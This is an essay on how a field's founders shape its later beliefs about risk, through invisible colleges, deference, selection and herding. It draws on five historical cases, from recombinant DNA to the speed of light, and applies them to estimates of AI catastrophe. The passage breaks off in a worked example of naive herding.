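# How founding figures shape a new field's beliefs about risk, and what this means for estimates of AI catastrophe

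## What does it mean for founders to shape a field's beliefs?

A field's founders are the people whose early work set its questions, concepts or institutions. In a field that studies risk, they usually also supply the first estimates of how likely a disaster is. Many people who join later first learned of the danger from the founders' writing or got their first job from them. This makes the field's estimates hard for an outsider to use. Suppose a hundred people study a new danger and all put the chance of catastrophe near 20 percent. Their agreement is strong evidence if they reached that figure separately, but if ninety-nine of them took it from the hundredth, it is no stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

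Most real fields probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and nobody can tell where from the survey alone. The question matters in practice for estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, because the people who make them belong to a field only a few decades old.

### The founder effect

The term "founder effect" comes from genetics, where the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr set out the idea in 1942. When a few animals start a new population, they carry only a small part of the variety in the population they left, and their descendants may be uniform for that reason alone. Tyler's *The Real Founder Effect* quotes at length Mayr's example of the reef heron. Over most of its range, between 10 and 30 percent of the birds are white and the rest are grey. In New Zealand and on the Marquesas Islands all of them are grey, while on the Tuamotu Islands half are white. Mayr thought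 the most likely reason was the make-up of the first birds to arrive, so grey feathers need not be an advantage in New Zealand.

This can easily happen by chance. If one bird in five is white and five founders are drawn at random, the group will contain no white birds about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

In a field of research, the founder effect is the first members' lasting influence on the field's later beliefs, beyond what the evidence alone would produce. If the founders were right and later members would have reached the same view anyway, there is no founder effect on that belief, even if everyone admires the founders. Measuring the effect requires knowing what the field would have believed with different founders. This is hard to know because a field normally starts only once, whereas Mayr could compare several islands.

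Tyler adds that the first animals to cross a barrier are probably not a random sample of their species, since the crossing favours the strong. This version fits ideas better than Mayr's original, because the first people to work full time on a danger that nearly everyone else ignores are also unlikely to be typical in how probable they think it is. The analogy fails in another respect, because a student can find a flaw in a founder's argument and reject it, whereas a chick cannot reject the colour it inherits.

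### Invisible colleges and lineages

A founder's belief can reach a hundred people in different cities through what Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science who counted papers and citations, called an invisible college. Price wrote in 1963 that science had grown too large for anybody to follow, so researchers formed unofficial groups of up to about a hundred people, roughly as many as in the opening example. Members sent one another drafts and visited one another's institutions. Over a few years, he wrote, "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else" (quoted in Harvey, 2012, *Social Research Glossary*).

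The American sociologist Diana Crane tested whether these groups existed. This was an open question at the time, because scientists in an area might have read each other's papers without any personal contact, as Crane (1989) recalled in *How Scientists Communicate*. For a study published in 1969, Crane mailed a questionnaire to rural sociologists who had all published on agricultural innovations, and asked about their ties to other scientists. Crane put the answers into a matrix, with the people who did the naming on one side and the people they named on the other. Multiplying such a matrix by itself shows indirect ties. If A named B and B named C, the product links A to C.

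*Diana Crane* (2011), a post on the Science and Society blog, reports that eight people had written more than ten papers on the problem, 44 had written fewer but were still working on it, and 95 had published something and moved on. The eight were at the centre. Crane found that a tie to one or more of the highly productive scientists brought a less productive one into a large network of influence and communication. Respondents named people outside the area about as often as people inside it (51 percent against 49). But their outside choices were spread widely, and only one outsider was named more than ten times, so no outside group could have had as much influence as the central eight.

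Crane's book *Invisible Colleges* (1972) drew on more material, covering 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology. In each area a few scientists did much of the recruiting and influencing, and from this Crane inferred, in words that Harvey quotes, that "consensus concerning a paradigm for an area may emerge from a small group". (A paradigm is a shared framework of problems and methods.) Crane also distinguished the invisible college, which is open to ideas from elsewhere, from what she called a school, whose members accept a leader's system uncritically and may start their own journal to escape outside referees. A small group of strong founders therefore does not by itself make a field closed.

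Crane mostly measured who was in touch with whom, and measured much less of what they believed. Chubin (1985), in *Beyond Invisible Colleges*, quotes a review in which the sociologist Hagstrom complained that Crane's book contained almost nothing on the intellectual content of the fields. Hagstrom also doubted a claim central to her argument, that a field's publications follow an S-shaped curve because ideas spread by contact, as a fashion or an infection does. Straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of the graphs just as well. Crane later granted that the data had been very limited and the model "highly speculative". The studies do establish that a few people were in a position to shape the beliefs of the rest, but not whether they did so.

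A companion study, *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (1969), comes closer to answering it. Crane-Hervé (the same Crane) and Lécuyer followed every publication in one problem area of sociology over twenty-five years. About a third of the area's innovations appeared when only 5 percent of its eventual authors had published. The most widely used ones seem to have passed from person to person, and an innovation needed a highly visible scientist associated with it to spread this way. In the last decade of the period, researchers produced and adopted fewer new ideas, which Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer interpret as growing resistance.

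Some of this has an innocent explanation. The first people into an area find the easy ideas, and the area may slow down as those run out. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the part about visibility, though it is quite possible that the visible scientists also had the best ideas.

An intellectual lineage is a line of people linked over time by teaching, mentoring, hiring or formative reading, whereas an invisible college is a group of people who talk to each other at a given time. Mathematicians have kept unusually good records of their lineages. *The classical origin of modern mathematics* (Gargiulo, Caen and colleagues, 2016) divided 186,505 scholars from an online genealogy that reaches back to the 14th century into 84 families of teachers and students. The 24 largest families held 65 percent of the scholars. Many students had two advisors, so the researchers had to cut links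 to get separate families, which is a reason for some caution about the method. In any case, we can infer little about what two mathematicians think today from a common ancestor several centuries back.

*The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that something passes from teacher to student. The number of fields a scientist has entered grows roughly as the number of papers they have published raised to a power β, which is higher for generalists. Among 87,840 scientists with known advisors, students tended to resemble their advisors in β, though the resemblance was weaker for an advisor's later students. In a larger sample, the reference a scientist cited most tended to be one they had encountered early in their career, which fits the idea that formative reading has a lasting influence.

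Neither result is about belief. Moving between fields is a style of work, and a researcher can cite a paper for thirty years while disagreeing with it. The resemblance that Lin and colleagues interpret as transmission from advisor to student could also come from students' choice of advisor, since a student who already likes to move between fields may well pick an advisor who does too.

### Three explanations of agreement

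The same difficulty arises for beliefs. *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides* (Sulik, Rim and colleagues, 2025) examines why psychology splits into schools of thought. It reports a survey of 7,973 researchers in psychology and related disciplines on sixteen disputed themes, such as whether personality is stable across life. Researchers in different camps may know different findings, or may have trained in laboratories that taught them one theory and little about its rivals. They may also differ in temperament and have chosen their laboratories to match, since graduate students mostly pick where they go. The survey gives some support to this last explanation. For example, researchers who were more tolerant of ambiguity were less likely to see human behaviour as rational self-interest. These are associations, so the survey cannot show that temperament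 came first, but a camp's teachers alone do not fully explain why its members agree.

Agreement about risk within a field has three possible explanations. Members may agree because of shared evidence, having looked at the same facts and arguments, which point one way. They may agree because of influence, where one person's belief or advocacy has changed another's belief. Or the agreement may be a selection effect, which results from who joins, who stays or who is surveyed, without anyone changing their mind.

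All three can give exactly the same survey result. Imagine three fields of a hundred people, each with a median estimate of 20 percent.

- In one field, every member has studied the same ten experiments and worked out a figure alone. The figures cluster around 20 percent.
- In another, the members' first guesses ran from under 1 percent to 90 percent. Then they all read the founder's book, trusted its author, and moved to about 20 percent.
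- In the last, ten thousand people heard about the danger. Of these, 9,900 thought the chance was about 0.1 percent and went off to do something else, and the hundred who thought it was about 20 percent stayed and became the field. The founder changed nobody's estimate.

An outsider should treat these three fields differently. Where the members worked alone, the outsider should move a good way towards 20 percent, but the evidence is still ten experiments whose implications a hundred people have checked, rather than a hundred pieces of evidence. Where the members trusted the founder, the outsider has the founder's opinion, plus whatever the others noticed as they read. In the field that formed by selection, the answers missing from the survey matter most, because the average over all ten thousand people is only 0.3 percent. The outsider shouldn't adopt that number instead, since most of those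 who left may have thought about the danger for only five minutes. But the outsider can't tell from the survey that the 20 percent reflects who stayed.

Real cases mix all three, and evidence and influence overlap. A founder who persuades people with a good argument has both influenced them and given them evidence. Deference is the more troublesome part of influence. It means moving one's belief towards another person's because of who holds it, apart from the arguments given.

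### Why people defer, and why risk fields are exposed

Deference is often sensible. A newcomer who has spent a weekend studying a danger might put the risk at 2 percent, then learn that a founder of the field, who has worked on it for ten years, puts it at 20 percent. The founder has very likely met the newcomer's objections before, knows which ones have answers, and has seen arguments the newcomer has not. The gap is therefore some evidence that the newcomer has missed something. Nobody has time to work through every important question from the beginning, and patients defer to doctors for the same reason.

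The case for deferring to a founder depends on the premise that the founder's ten years of work taught them something about the answer. Ten years spent defending a position can also just make a person better at defending it. Deference also creates a collective problem, even when the founder is wise. If a hundred newcomers each defer sensibly, the survey will contain the founder's estimate a hundred times. The outsider would want each newcomer's independent impression, which is what that person would believe from the arguments and evidence before allowing for what others think.

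In medicine, outcomes limit the damage a mistaken authority can do, because patient records eventually show whether treatments work. A young field that studies a catastrophe has much less of this protection. It has few experts, so a newcomer who wants a second opinion may end up asking the founder's former student. Feedback is slow, and because the event has never happened, there is no past frequency to compare with anyone's estimate.

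### p(doom) and log-odds

A person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of control is nicknamed p(doom). Definitions and time limits vary, so two people who both answer "10 percent" may not agree. One may mean extinction by 2100, and the other any permanent loss of human control, at any time.

Independent pieces of evidence are easier to combine in log-odds than in probabilities, because in log-odds they add. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, so its log-odds are about −2.2. Suppose someone at 10 percent learns a fact that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. That adds the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and brings the total to −1.1, which is odds of 1 to 3, or 25 percent. A second, independent fact of the same strength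 brings it to 0, or 50 percent. But if the second fact is only the first one repeated by someone who heard it from the same source, the right answer is still 25 percent. A person who says 50 percent has committed redundancy neglect, which means treating opinions that share a source as if they were independent.

On the same scale, the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk. Suppose one camp puts the risk at 10 percent over a century and another at 1 percent, both spread evenly over the years. The first camp gives a decade without catastrophe a probability of about 99.0 percent, and the second about 99.9 percent. A quiet decade therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of about 1.01, a shift of 0.01 in log-odds, compared with 1.1 from the single fact above. Other evidence, such as experiments on AI systems, can change people's estimates much more. But people must first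 agree on how an experiment bears on the catastrophe, and for that they often rely on concepts that came from the founders.

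## What became of founders' warnings and estimates in earlier fields?

Researchers in older fields have had more time to find out whether their founders were right. Three of the five cases below began with warnings about gene splicing, the ozone layer and self-replicating machines. The other two began with estimates of how much carbon dioxide warms the Earth and of the speed of light. Estimates are often easier to check than warnings. Physicists eventually measured the speed of light almost exactly, so we can see how far their earlier results were biased towards the value they expected.

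### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and in 1971 other scientists objected that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg shelved the experiment.

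By 1974 the technique had become much easier. Berg called a few leading molecular biologists, including James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, to a meeting at MIT, and the group drafted an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

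Eleven people signed the letter, which appeared in *Science* that July. Many scientists protested, but every laboratory seems to have complied. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The letter contained almost no data, and its signers admitted that nobody had demonstrated a risk. Much of its influence must therefore have come from who they were.

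About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next, though they still had little data. The conference concluded that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. Some well-known participants objected, including Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier and now wanted to end the moratorium without such rules.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. Donald Fredrickson, its director at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. Molecular biologists had written them without enough advice from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become an epidemic germ. This looks like a founder effect in the strict sense.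 The evidence about *E. coli* already existed in 1974, but the people who knew it best belonged to another discipline, and a different group of founders might have worried less.

The rules then barely changed for thirty months, even though many of the scientists who had asked for them had changed their minds. NIH had included no procedure for revising them. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, opponents filed two lawsuits, and each proposed relaxation went through public hearings. According to the magazine Distillations, Berg complained to a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". The revised rules took effect in January 1979, and NIH relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s.

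Twenty years after Asilomar, two of its organisers, Berg and Singer (1995), recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that some scientists had insisted from the start that the altered cells posed no risk. They reported that the "overwhelming assessment" by 1995 was that those scientists had been right. By then, scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

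If a million experiments produce no accident, the chance of an accident in a typical experiment is below about 3 in a million, with 95 percent confidence. But the experiments that most worried the letter's signers were a small share of the total, and in the early years scientists did them only under containment or not at all. The record is therefore weaker evidence about what would have happened if everyone had gone ahead in 1974 without containment.

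Berg and Singer still think the caution was right, and they recommend rules that start strict and loosen as knowledge accumulates. They are defending their own decision, but the defence is reasonable. The founders never put a probability on disaster. They said that they did not know, and asked for time to find out. They also wanted to use the technique themselves, so they had good reason to notice evidence that it was safe. The founder of a field that exists to study a danger has less reason to look for such evidence.

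### Ozone

A month before Berg's letter appeared, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning that held up much better. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had studied chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that manufacturers then put in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

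Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Later in 1974 Molina and Rowland estimated that the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, would eventually shrink by 7 to 13 percent if industry kept releasing CFCs at the same rate.

The US National Academy of Sciences put its best estimate of the eventual ozone loss at about 7 percent in 1976, 16.5 percent in 1979, 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. The estimates changed mostly because the models depended on the speeds of dozens of chemical reactions, and chemists kept finding that some of those speeds were wrong. In 1977, for example, they found that one reaction that affects how much chlorine is free to attack ozone was far faster than anyone had assumed, and the estimates rose.

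Ozone researchers did not stick to their founders' estimate. By 1984 the official estimate of ozone loss was well below Molina and Rowland's range, and a careful reader could reasonably have decided that the two had exaggerated.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted a drop like this. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but NASA's software had flagged them as probable errors, and its scientists were still checking them when the British paper came out.

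The models had all left out the same chemistry. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone as soon as the sun returns in spring. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986, and research flights the next year found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide (ClO) was high. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs, in September 1987, while scientists were still analysing the data from those flights.

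Molina and Rowland were right about the danger and its cause, and shared a Nobel prize for this work in 1995. They were wrong about where most of the ozone loss would occur, expecting it about 40 kilometres up rather than in the lower stratosphere over the pole. Nobody can check their estimate of 7 to 13 percent, because the treaty stopped the releases it was based on. The Academy followed the evidence in its reports, but its range of 2 to 4 percent was still far too narrow, because every model lacked a reaction that better measurements of the other reactions could not reveal.

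### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology never produced evidence comparable to the Halley Bay measurements. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, described an "assembler", a machine that would build things by placing molecules one at a time. Some assemblers would be able to copy themselves. Drexler calculated that if copying took a thousand seconds, one machine would have about 68 billion descendants after ten hours (36 doublings). Copies that escaped and fed on ordinary matter might destroy the living world within days, a scenario nicknamed "grey goo".

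Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for nanotechnology. The book's influential readers included the young Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a founder of AI safety, who made an early forecast of nanotechnology's dangers. Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, also read it, and his 2000 essay in *Wired* brought grey goo to a much wider public. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel prize in chemistry, credited the book with starting his interest in the field.

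Smalley became Drexler's best-known opponent. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler could not work because its fingers would be too fat and too sticky. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so the machine would need many fingers in a space too small to hold them, and the atoms would stick to the fingers instead of going where they should. Drexler replied that his proposal had never involved a finger for every atom. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already build complicated molecules without fingers.

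When Drexler and Smalley debated in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he pointed out that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon, and he asked what chemistry Drexler had in mind. Drexler answered that a machine could hold reactive molecules in the right positions without water, as in designs he had published in 1992. Smalley was not persuaded, and accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of monsters.

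Smalley's argument about fingers was weak because it applied to a machine Drexler had not proposed. His question about the chemistry was much better. Drexler had calculations and a general case that the reactions were possible, but nobody had built a device that could carry out a useful range of them.

Drexler revised the warning in 2004. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, Drexler argued that a molecular factory would not need any machine that could move around and copy itself. Tools fixed in place would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would make grey goo by accident. Someone could still make it deliberately, but Drexler and Phoenix thought other deliberate uses of molecular manufacturing, such as new weapons, were a more pressing worry. Drexler also expressed regret at having used the term "grey goo", but continued to defend the claim that molecular manufacturing was possible.

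Two years later, and twenty years after the book, a committee of the US National Research Council examined that claim. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do, and it could neither confirm nor reject the book's central idea. No assembler has appeared since, which is strong evidence against forecasts that one was close but much weaker evidence against the claim that one is possible.

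Concern about grey goo still faded. Drexler's own argument was probably part of the reason, but the people in the field had also changed. The US government started a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, and most of the money went to chemistry, electronics and materials. Many of the researchers it attracted had never shared Drexler's worries. Smalley also had a practical reason to want the worry to go away, since public alarm could threaten the funding. A field can therefore move away from its founder's view without better evidence, and the decline of Drexler's view within nanotechnology may be a selection effect, as its early popularity may have been.

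### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Simple physics gives a little more than 1°C. Feedbacks add to this, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and because clouds and ice change too. Clouds are the hardest part to predict.

In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C. Hausfather (2018) explains in *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’* that the range rested on physical intuition and just two early climate models. Syukuro Manabe, who had built one of the models, later recalled that they gave about 2 and about 4 degrees, and that Charney subtracted half a degree from the lower figure and added half a degree to the higher.

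The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used the same range as Charney's committee in its first three reports. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 but moved it back to 1.5°C in its next report, so after more than thirty years of research the official range was again the same as the committee's.

Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues had already argued in 1998 that the range was serving as an "anchoring device". Lahn's *Boundary Objects* summarises their history of it. Modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare models. Then the scientists writing assessment reports needed a short way to tell governments how much warming to expect, and the range of model results became an estimate of a property of the real climate. In 1995 the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, presented the range to the first conference of the UN climate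 treaty as one of the main scientific messages. Governments now wanted this number, which gave scientists a reason to keep estimating it.

Psychologists use "anchoring" to mean a person's failure to move far enough from the first number they hear. Van der Sluijs and colleagues mainly used it to describe how a stable range let modellers, other scientists and governments work together without agreeing on the reasons for it or what it meant. On their account, the range stayed the same while scientists changed their reasons for it and their interpretation of it. If they are right, even a committee whose members cared nothing for Charney's judgement would have had a reason to leave the range alone.

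Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, rejects the idea that so little had changed. He told Hausfather that Charney's committee didn't know how much it didn't know, and that "their estimate of uncertainty was, in my opinion, way, way too small". If an honest range in 1979 would have been 0.5 to 7°C, then a well-supported range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013 would be a great improvement, even though it matches the one Charney published. Scientists had learned more about the climate, which narrowed the range, but they had also learned to count sources of error that the committee had missed, which widened it by about as much.

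Both explanations could be partly true. A habit of keeping the old range unless there was a strong reason to change it would help explain why the two changes cancelled so exactly, twice ending on the same half-degrees, which would otherwise be quite a coincidence. But the IPCC also had new evidence for returning to 1.5°C. Studies that used records of recent warming were giving estimates of around 2°C, lower than the roughly 3°C from other methods. Individual researchers do not seem to have felt bound by the range. About 35 percent of the newest generation of climate models had a sensitivity above 4.5°C, and their builders published those results.

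A group led by the climate scientist Steven Sherwood finally narrowed the range in 2020. They worked out what each of three lines of evidence could exclude, as they explained in Carbon Brief's *Why low end climate sensitivity can now be ruled out*. Combining the evidence from the physics of feedbacks, the temperature record and the Earth's distant past gave a likely range of 2.6 to 4.1°C. Leaving out any one line widened the range only to 2.3 to 4.5°C. In 2021 the IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, half as wide as the one Charney's committee gave in 1979. Its best estimate was 3°C, the middle of the committee's range.

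As far as anyone can tell, the founders' central estimate was therefore right, and it took 42 years to halve the width of their range. If Dessler is right, though, they were partly lucky, and with only two models to go on, they should have been less confident and given a wider range.

### The speed of light and the bandwagon effect

In physics, we can measure how strongly an accepted value influences later ones. Albert Michelson, the most famous measurer of the speed of light, began a new measurement in California in 1929 and died soon after. Two collaborators, Pease and Pearson, finished the work and published the result in 1935, based on almost 3,000 readings. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, follows what happened next. The right-hand column compares each value with today's value of 299,792.458 kilometres per second.

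| Year | Result | Speed (km/s) | Stated uncertainty | Difference from today's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | ±6 | −18.5 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | ±15 | −21.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | ±10 | −21.5 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | ±14 | −16.5 |
| 1942 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 | ±4 | −16.5 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | ±9 | +0.5 |
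| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | ±2 | +3.5 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | ±2.4 | −0.1 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | ±0.25 | +0.2 |

Every result from 1935 to 1941 was too low, and the results agree closely. If the four measurements had been independent, with errors of the stated size, they would have landed this close together only about once in a hundred times. In 1957 the physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled the recommended values, reviewed a larger set of eight results. They came from six investigators using four quite different methods, whose errors would not be expected to fall in the same direction, yet they agreed about twice as well as they should have.

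Birge explained that a precise experiment has many faults at first and gives results far from the accepted value. The investigator looks for the faults and corrects them one by one until the result is near the accepted value. "Then he stops!" So, without anyone cheating, the faults that remain are the ones that happen to bring the answer close to what everybody expects.

Birge had helped to create the problem. Birge arrived at the uncertainty of ±6 for the 1935 result by treating the readings near the centre as good and setting aside the widely scattered rest. With all the readings, the uncertainty would have been about ±13, and the true value would have been only 1.3 standard deviations away, which is not unusual. (A standard deviation is the typical size of an error, and errors of more than three standard deviations are rare if the uncertainty is right.) Today's value is four standard deviations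 from the value Birge recommended, which had a stated uncertainty of ±4.

People with a practical problem helped correct the accepted speed of light. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radio signals between aircraft and ground stations, and found that the accepted speed gave slightly wrong distances. At 400 kilometres, the error shifts a position by about 22 metres. After the war Carl Aslakson, who was using a similar American system for surveying, checked the equipment and calculations for other faults, then worked backwards from known distances to find the speed. Mary Jane Camplair, an analyst at the US Army Map Service, had independently reached almost the same value. Radar engineers had to keep looking for faults even if they got the accepted speed, because their maps would still be wrong.

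Even so, in early 1951 a survey of the measurements recommended a compromise between the old group and the new one. A year later DuMond and Cohen, who had succeeded Birge as compilers, excluded every measurement made before Aslakson's.

Measurements from the same period tend to agree too closely. This is called the bandwagon effect, and the speed of light is only one example. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 1986, reprinted 2002) compared published estimates with the values that physicists later accepted. If the stated uncertainties were right, a 98 percent interval should miss the later value 2 percent of the time. Among 306 estimates of particle properties, the intervals missed 7 percent of the time. In seven other sets, each with 14 to 40 estimates, the miss rate ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent.

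These figures show that physicists were overconfident, but they don't by themselves show a bandwagon, because physicists could underestimate their errors without looking at anyone else's results. One set of measurements that agreed too closely with the expected value is better evidence. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a comparison of two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, whose ratio everyone knew should be one. Henrion and Fischhoff found that the results were bunched so tightly around one that the odds against such close agreement were 200 to 1.

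Jeng also describes a case in which a founder's authority influenced another physicist's measurements. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron that their theory said should equal 1, and got 1.02. The correct value is about 2. Samuel Barnett, an American physicist, had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein's result, he repeated the work and reported a figure between 1.1 and 1.4, closer to Einstein's result than to the correct value.

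A larger survey suggests that this kind of pull is common in physics. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity. In physics, but not in medicine, two results were more likely to agree if they had appeared close together in time. Bailey notes that either shared expectations or shared methods could produce this pattern, and the data cannot distinguish between them.

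Bailey's data also include tests in which many laboratories measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. In these tests, 12 percent of pairs of results differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty, compared with 2.4 percent in particle physics. If the uncertainties were correct and the errors normally distributed, fewer than one pair in a million would differ by that much. Particle physicists may be more careful, but some of their agreement may also come from knowing what to expect. Bailey thinks their results would disagree more without this bias. Some experimenters now use blind analysis, which hides the result from them until they have finished correcting it.

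A case from astronomy comes closer to a controlled comparison. In 2001 the Hubble Space Telescope's Key Project published a prominent value for the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy near our own. In *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007), Bradley Schaefer found that measurements made soon afterwards bunched around that value much more tightly than their stated errors allowed. Measurements of the neighbouring Small Magellanic Cloud, which the project's result did not concern in the same way, showed no such change. If astronomers had only got better at estimating their errors, both sets should have changed. Schaefer suspects that some researchers whose answers differed too much never submitted a paper, which would make part of the bunching a selection effect.

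Deference to leading physicists has spread both correct and mistaken beliefs. The cosmologist James Peebles, in *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024), says that before 2000 general relativity was more popular than the evidence merited, because leading physicists endorsed it. Later tests supported it very well. The same deference led many physicists to believe that the cosmological constant, a term in Einstein's equations that can speed up the expansion of the universe, was negligible. Peebles and a few others objected that this didn't fit the measured density of matter, and they turned out to be right.

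### What made correction fast or slow?

Five cases chosen with hindsight cannot give a base rate for how often founders are right. These cases are famous because something dramatic happened, such as a hole in the ozone layer or a public quarrel. Warnings that everyone forgot are missing, and so are founders whose first estimate was correct and caused no argument. Even if the cases were a random sample, five would be far too few. If we count the founders as right in two of them, ozone and climate sensitivity, the true rate could still be anything from about 5 to 85 percent. The cases are more useful for seeing what allows a field to find its founders' mistakes.

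The time it took to confirm or revise these warnings and estimates varied greatly. For recombinant DNA, NIH first relaxed its rules less than five years after Berg's letter. The low value for the speed of light lasted about fifteen years, and Molina and Rowland waited thirteen years for strong evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone on a large scale. The range for climate sensitivity took 42 years to narrow for good. Drexler's central claim is still unsettled.

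Much of this depended on how easily the founder's claim could be tested. Biologists could do thousands of experiments a year with recombinant DNA, and each was a small test. A doubling of carbon dioxide takes a century or more, and the Earth then takes far longer to finish warming, so climate scientists had to combine indirect evidence. Nobody could test an assembler without first building one. It also helped when the evidence came from people who weren't trying to test the founder's belief. Farman's team had kept up routine measurements at Halley Bay since the 1950s, and the radar engineers only wanted accurate positions. Neither group could make its instruments agree by adjusting them towards the accepted answer.

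Incentives also mattered, though the cases give only a rough idea of how much. Berg and the other signers wanted to do the experiments they had stopped, so they welcomed good news about safety. The manufacturers of CFCs had money and a strong motive to find flaws in Molina and Rowland's chemistry, and the warning is more credible because it survived their scrutiny. In both cases, somebody able to do the research would gain if the founders were wrong. Even after scientists changed their minds, rules based on the old belief could stay in force, as NIH's guidelines did for thirty months.

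The founders made different kinds of mistakes. The hazard that Berg's group feared has not appeared, so their concern was misplaced, though they had claimed only that it was possible. Drexler later decided that accidental grey goo had been the wrong thing to stress. The estimate of the speed of light was off by only 0.006 percent, but its stated uncertainty was four times too small. Charney's committee got the centre of its range right, but had too little evidence to justify such a narrow range.

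Overconfidence is the most common fault in these cases, and the founders' successors shared it. The Academy's 1984 range for ozone loss was narrower than Molina and Rowland's and further from what later happened. An outsider who adopts an early estimate should therefore probably widen the range around it before moving its centre, especially when later estimates agree with it and rely on the same methods. Estimates of AI catastrophe are harder to correct than estimates of the speed of light were, and in some ways they resemble Drexler's warning, since nobody can safely test the predicted catastrophe. But researchers can experiment on existing AI systems, which they could not do with an assembler.

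## Why can one early opinion be counted many times?

The physicists who measured the speed of light in the 1930s already knew Michelson's result, so their agreement with it was weaker confirmation than it seemed. Michelson's fame may have contributed to that agreement. But even when nobody cares about fame and everyone reports honestly, an early opinion can gain far too much weight if people overlook that the others they listen to have also been listening to each other.

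### Naive herding

The economists Eyster and Rabin (2010) modeled such a group. Its members start at even odds on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a danger is real. Each has one private piece of evidence, which economists call a signal. The signals are independent and equally good on average. The members speak one at a time, and each hears every earlier opinion before stating a probability.

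In log-odds, call the signals s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and the stated opinions a₁, a₂, a₃. The first person has nothing else to go on, so a₁ = s₁. The second person adds their own signal to the first opinion:

a₂ = a₁ + s₂ = s₁ + s₂

This is correct. The third person hears both opinions and should notice that the second already includes the first. The right move is to add s₃ to a₂ and ignore a₁. A naive person treats the two opinions as separate evidence and adds everything up:

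a₃ = a₁ + a₂ + s₃ = 2s₁ + s₂ + s₃

The fourth person does the same with three opinions:

a₄ = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + s₄ = 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄

After the second person, the weight on the first signal doubles with each new person, so the nth person gives it a weight of 2^(n−2). The tenth person counts it 256 times and their own signal once. The nth person's weights add up to 2^(n−1), so the first signal makes up half of the total however many people join, and the second makes up a quarter from the third person on.

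Suppose a founder has a signal of +1, which favours the danger being real, and the next three people each have a signal of −0.5, which counts against it.

| Person | Own signal | Naive opinion | Correct opinion |
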